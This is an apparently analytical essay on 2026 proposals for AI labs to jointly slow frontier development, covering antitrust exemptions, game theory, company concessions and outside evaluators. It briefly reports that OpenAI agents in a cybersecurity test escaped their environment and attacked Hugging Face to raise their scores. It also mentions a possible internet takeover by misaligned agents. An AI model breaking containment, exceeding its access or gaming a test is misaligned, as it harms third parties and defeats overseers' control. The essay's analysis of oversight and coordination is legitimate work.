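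- The firms must tell the Justice Department beforehand which risk they are addressing and how far the restriction goes.
- Reducing that risk must be their exclusive purpose, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serving any other.
- If someone sues, the firms have to prove their good faith and their purpose.
- The attorney general can still ask a court to stop an agreement that is likely to increase the overall danger.

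The firms would need to give notice but not get approval. The bill also has two weaknesses as a defence against cartels. It explicitly says that it does not permit price-fixing or dividing up markets, but only in relation to the part on sharing information, not the part on delays. The notices would also stay secret, so customers and new competitors could not check whether the firms kept their promises.

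The sponsors said little about slowing down. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage. In it, Google endorses the bill and mentions sharing threat intelligence and working on standards. Support for the bill in July is therefore weak evidence of support for a joint pause.

In June, Representative Bob Latta had proposed a similar exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It covers exchanges of information to coordinate a delay but, unlike the Senate bill, does not expressly cover agreements. It gives no immunity if the attorney general or the FTC determines that the firms are acting in bad faith or are unreasonably anticompetitive. Firms could lose their protection because an administration changed its mind, so the exemption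 is a poor basis for a long pause. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

The administration's first response to the September request was hostile. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The companies still approached both Congress and the regulators. Law360 reported the administration's answer under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

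Ferguson's suspicion has a sound basis in economics. A cartel that only slows its own members down will lose customers to newcomers, so it also needs regulations that hold newcomers back. But a sincere safety agreement needs such regulations too, because a newcomer that ignored the agreement could cause the catastrophe. Either kind of firm would therefore ask for both an exemption and regulation, so the details of the request matter more than the combination.

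### An exemption, guidance or neither

Critics of an exemption disagree about what should replace it. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the companies' request "a ruse". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and called on Congress to help regulate AI (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

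On the other side, Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that a bill like the Senate's would stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. Felstead also wants a narrow mechanism for safety agreements, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. But he opposes a general exemption and thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at specified danger levels.

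Most of the antitrust experts who answered anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the agencies had neither the authority nor the expertise to trade competition against safety. This expert preferred guidance because the agencies could withdraw it more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

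The agencies can give guidance by publishing general guidelines or by reviewing a specific plan. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that in July they were updating their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. To have a plan reviewed, a firm can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the agencies aimed to answer urgent review requests within a week.

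Guidance would be enough for joint research, shared tests and reports of dangerous incidents, where the legal risk is already modest. It would do much less for a pause, because a favorable letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, state governments or the next administration. The subscribers could have filed their September lawsuit even if the companies had received one.

An exemption would remove the legal risk of agreeing to pause, and it might also allow courts to enforce the agreement, which they won't do if it is illegal. Enforcement matters most in a prisoner's dilemma, where permission to cooperate changes nothing unless breaches are penalized. An exemption is worth considering for firms that can't restrain each other otherwise, but the Senate bill would need stronger protection against a cartel. Congress could require an outside assessor to confirm the danger, publish the notices with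 security details removed, set an end date that firms could extend only with new evidence, and require firms to put the money they save into safety.

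## Apply the steps to the calls for a slowdown in 2026

The companies that asked for the exemption had spent much of the year saying that AI was moving too fast. By early December, twelve weeks had passed since a public call for a slowdown, so we can compare what the companies said with what they did, and both with the models.

### From Davos to the second essay

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Hassabis said that "maybe it would be good to have a slightly slower pace". Amodei replied, "I would prefer that." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* concluded that they were trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to slow down but neither would do it alone, though players in a stag hunt can be in the same position. *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Hassabis also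 said that week that shortages of memory chips were limiting progress and that this might be a good thing. An advantage of a shortage that slows everyone is that nobody needs to trust a rival.

In the summer, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to raise their scores. OpenAI paused its training in response, and Altman said that developers might have to pace themselves (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). In July, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which eventually had 1,171 signatures. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research.

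The statement didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge could help in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

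Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that two things had changed his mind: AI was now speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He proposed giving outside evaluators access to every leading company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

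The government responded on 29 September with a one-page White House accord, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits, which could rise as safeguards improve, on how far superintelligence may exceed people (OpenAI's *People must remain in control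 of the future*).

The software developer Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, noticed that Amodei wants to limit how fast AI advances, while OpenAI wants to limit how far it advances. A speed limit preserves the leader's position, whereas a ceiling lets rivals catch up. Companies that expect to be ahead should therefore prefer a speed limit, and companies that expect to be behind should prefer a ceiling.

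### What the companies gave up

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it takes no sacrifice to make and commits nobody to anything. Endorsing a slowdown on social media is a clear example. Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker has no reason to lie. But in the LessWrong example with a 20% risk, a developer that has decided to build gets −10 if its rival pauses and −18 if its rival builds too. It wants the rival to pause, so it will promise to pause whether or not it plans to.

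The acts in this table cost something.

| Developer | What it did | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Postponed its public share offering | Money from the stock market, for now |
| OpenAI | Agreed to admit four outside assessors | Some secrecy |
| Anthropic | Gave six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, employee-like access | Some secrecy |
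| Anthropic | Moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | Moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects | Their work on capabilities |
| Anthropic | Promised not to use a new frontier model to improve later ones for 14 days | A few days per model |

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI each signed the accord or belong to a group that did, but none of them appears to have announced a delay of its own.

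OpenAI paused in September because a research model had gained access to the internet. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But a developer with no rivals would also stop to fix such a problem, so the pause is evidence of some care but not much evidence about coordination. The repairs outlasted the pause. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

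Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, because Amodei said that no particular incident had caused it (Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company is using the time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, the files a thief would need to copy the model, but both improvements also have commercial value. Pretraining is only the first stage of building a model, and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

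The 14-day wait sets research back by less than 14 days, because researchers can still use the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, waiting two weeks for it would set research back by only 2.3 days. If it would double the speed of research, the setback would be a week. The wait therefore delays research most when AI is improving itself quickly, which is also when the wait is most useful. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of at least 60 days, and Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, pointed out that the promise made by Amodei's own company falls far short of that.

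### Whether progress slowed

AI progress did not slow down by any public measure. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one capability index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally take around four months. OpenAI had published *Path to Astra*, its assessment of GPT-6 Astra's dangers, only ten weeks before Fable 5.2's release.

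Releases did not become less frequent either. Google released four models in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a new cybersecurity model on 5 November and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads on 9 November.

This is weaker evidence against the companies than it looks. Much of the work on a model released in November was done before September, and a delay to pretraining in November won't affect releases until 2027. At Epoch's long-run rate, the index rises about 1.6 points in six weeks, and a difference that small would be hard to notice among the usual jumps.

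Altman's definition of a slowdown is even harder to check. He wrote that progress would remain rapid, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Capability scores can't show whether that has happened, because nobody observes how fast AI would have advanced otherwise. Outsiders would do better to look at the inputs to development, such as when training runs start, how long they pause, and how many people work on each project.

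### What each leader would want without rivals

Amodei thought that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the summer might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, and that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. On Bostrom's method, a person with 40 years left to live has about a 5% chance of dying during a two-year delay. Waiting is worth it to that person if it cuts a 10% risk of catastrophe to about 5%, even if they want the technology as soon as possible. Amodei has personal reasons to want it soon, as he wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. So on his own account of the risks, even a monopolist with his hopes for medicine should slow down, though he has not given a number for how much the extra time would help.

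Amodei wrote in November that with the right choices, developers can make the risks very small. Suppose a developer in the LessWrong example believed that its own methods reduced the risk to 2%. Building while its rival paused would then be worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 8, compared with 0 for keeping the pause. A developer that trusts its own precautions is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and may believe it is acting responsibly when it defects. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but a company whose whole business depends on the opposite belief will probably be slow to reach that conclusion.

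### The prize and the distance between rivals

The prize has grown quickly. In January, Transformer reported that Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $350 billion and that OpenAI hoped for $750–830 billion. By late September, Anthropic's draft prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking funds at about $1.4 trillion. Some of this growth reflects current sales, but investors are also paying for the chance of winning. If the prize in the LessWrong example doubled and catastrophe stayed as bad, the risk of catastrophe needed to make a joint pause stable would rise from 10% to 18%.

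Martin argued in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the market's reaction would discourage a slowdown even if the companies were sincere. AI shares did fall after the September statements. By deciding to stay private, OpenAI removed one source of pressure, although it still needs investors. In October, Anthropic filed to go public. Its filing gives public shareholders almost no control, as Fortune reported that month, so they could sell their shares but could not vote for a faster pace.

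The leaders are also very close. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking on 28 October, Fable 5.2 set Epoch's record on 9 November, and on 17 November Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. For companies this close, a few weeks can decide who is first. But the lead changes hands so often that the decisiveness of the race looks low, unless self-improving AI soon makes one of these short leads permanent. Amodei's speed limit is aimed at that possibility.

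### What rivals can see

Each company can test the others' products on the day of release but can't easily see what they have built and not released. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the delay before companies learn what their rivals have built determines whether restraint lasts. Embedded evaluators could shorten that delay. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication.

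METR is on both lists, so one organisation can now see some of what happens inside two of the three leading developers. That is a step towards the mutual auditor described earlier, although METR has no power to trigger a pause. It can't simply pass one company's secrets to the other, but it could say publicly whether each was keeping its promises.

The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that this will work. Bank supervisors have power because the law puts them in the bank, whereas an AI company can ask its evaluators to leave. The evaluators also earn far less than the engineers beside them and may hope for a job at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed after hiding its debts. The comparison is fair for judgements about safety, which leave room for a friendly interpretation,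 but it applies less to plain facts. Whether Anthropic used a new model for AI research on the model's tenth day has a yes or no answer, and an evaluator that got it wrong would risk its reputation with everyone else.

OpenAI has suggested that companies also publish their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Publishing the scores of unreleased models would show rivals how far each company had got. But the companies would have to test their models on the same hidden text, because a model can score misleadingly well on text it was trained on. Training that improves reasoning after pretraining may make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity, so a developer could comply with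 a perplexity limit and still pull ahead.

### Newcomers and the government

Amodei acknowledged that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. If that lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, companies moving at three quarters of China's speed would use it up in two years, and companies moving at half China's speed in one year. A six-week delay across the industry would use up nearly a quarter of the lead. A six-month lead is enough for what the companies have done so far, but not for the longest slowdown that Amodei says would help, unless China slows down too or export controls hold it back.

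Smaller companies see a different danger. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would set the standards and the speed limit for everyone. He has an obvious interest in making this objection, but newcomers that have no part in writing the rules will have little reason to respect them.

The US government permits any company to slow down alone and encourages outside audits. So far, it has not given the companies the antitrust exemption or the law they want, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down wider cooperation with Beijing. However, Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. Under these conditions, companies can slow down only by taking small steps separately and watching whether others follow.

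### Which models fit the record

| Model | What it predicts for close rivals | Comparison with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | Calls for joint restraint, but no restraint that costs a company more than it gains | Fits if Anthropic's delay pays for itself in better security |
| Stag hunt | Racing while trust is low, with attempts to build trust | Fits |
| Armstrong and colleagues, with capabilities public | Companies that are level drop nearly all precautions | Does not fit |
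| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Companies warn, ask for regulation and keep investing; if one convincingly slows, others follow | First part fits; too early to judge the second |
| Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model | Either racing or pacing, and a benefit from revealing internal progress | Evaluators fit; no sign yet of a slower frontier |

Armstrong and colleagues' model probably doesn't fit this case, because the slightest lead decides the race in that model, and Anthropic evidently doesn't think a six-week delay would make it lose the race. The models in which a small lead only improves the odds of winning fit better.

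It is still hard to tell whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A company would behave differently in the two games only if it were confident its rivals had slowed down, and no company has been in that position yet. In the pacing model, a 14-day wait helps only if safety work can catch up in that time. Amodei's preference for 60 days suggests he doesn't think it can.

The only sign that a company responded to a rival's restraint involves evaluators. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September, Altman called them a "great idea", and OpenAI had its own agreements nine weeks later. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When new employees choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. Competition for staff thus gives companies a private benefit from practices that benefit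 the public. However, evaluators cost little compared with a delay, so the episode doesn't show that rivals would match anything expensive.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a stronger objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into the race for capabilities as well as the race to the top, which is a poor trade-off if the safety practices at the "top" are still inadequate.

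### Sincere, self-serving or empty

Three explanations of the companies' behaviour have serious support. The first is that their leaders mean what they say and are trying to coordinate. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's voluntary delay. The strongest evidence against it is a New York Times report, which Basu mentions, that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

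The second is that the companies want to shape regulation before others do it for them. In September, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that each of his proposals benefits Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the law to require. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks also called the November plan regulatory capture. Two details in the plan count against this reading, because a company that only wanted protection would ask for the opposite of both. Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they comply with the rules.

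Both explanations can be true at once, as they are in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Anthropic would probably be better off under a joint limit, and that matters more for predicting what it will do than whether Amodei cares about humanity.

The third explanation, that the statements are empty, fits OpenAI's November proposal best. Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". OpenAI did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which outsiders could at least turn into a test. In October it had also promised concrete proposals for pacing that would combine collective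 action with government measures to change incentives (OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). But the limit doesn't commit OpenAI to anything until it specifies a number and who would check it.

The explanations also apply to different companies. Anthropic has sacrificed something by holding back when no incident forced it to. OpenAI has made sacrifices mostly after its own failures. Google and SpaceXAI have done little beyond expressing support.

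### Signs to watch for

Anthropic's next training run is due to start in January. A start on schedule would be consistent with any explanation, so evidence that the security and alignment work is finished, ideally from METR, would be more informative. If the work isn't finished and Anthropic delays again while OpenAI or Google releases a stronger model, that would be the most convincing act of restraint so far, because everyone could see what Anthropic was giving up. If Anthropic starts with the work unfinished and cites competition, as it did when it dropped its earlier promise to pause, the prisoner's dilemma would look like the better description.

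Whether restraint spreads will be clear from how the other companies respond. OpenAI or Google could adopt a waiting period, which would give Anthropic a reason to lengthen its own from 14 days towards 60. If no other company has adopted one after two or three more rounds of releases, Anthropic will have good reason to drop its waiting period. Google could also give evaluators the access METR has at Anthropic, since two inspected companies can't be confident about an equally advanced third company that isn't inspected.

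Outsiders should look at what evaluators report as well as how many there are. A published finding that a company broke its own rule, followed by a correction, would be a good sign despite the bad headlines. A resignation over blocked findings, or a redaction that hides whether a company kept its promise, would be a bad sign. Capability scores will become useful around the middle of 2027, when models delayed this winter should have come out. If the index is still rising faster than 14 points a year by then, and no company can point to a run it held back, the frontier will not have been paced in a way rivals could rely on.
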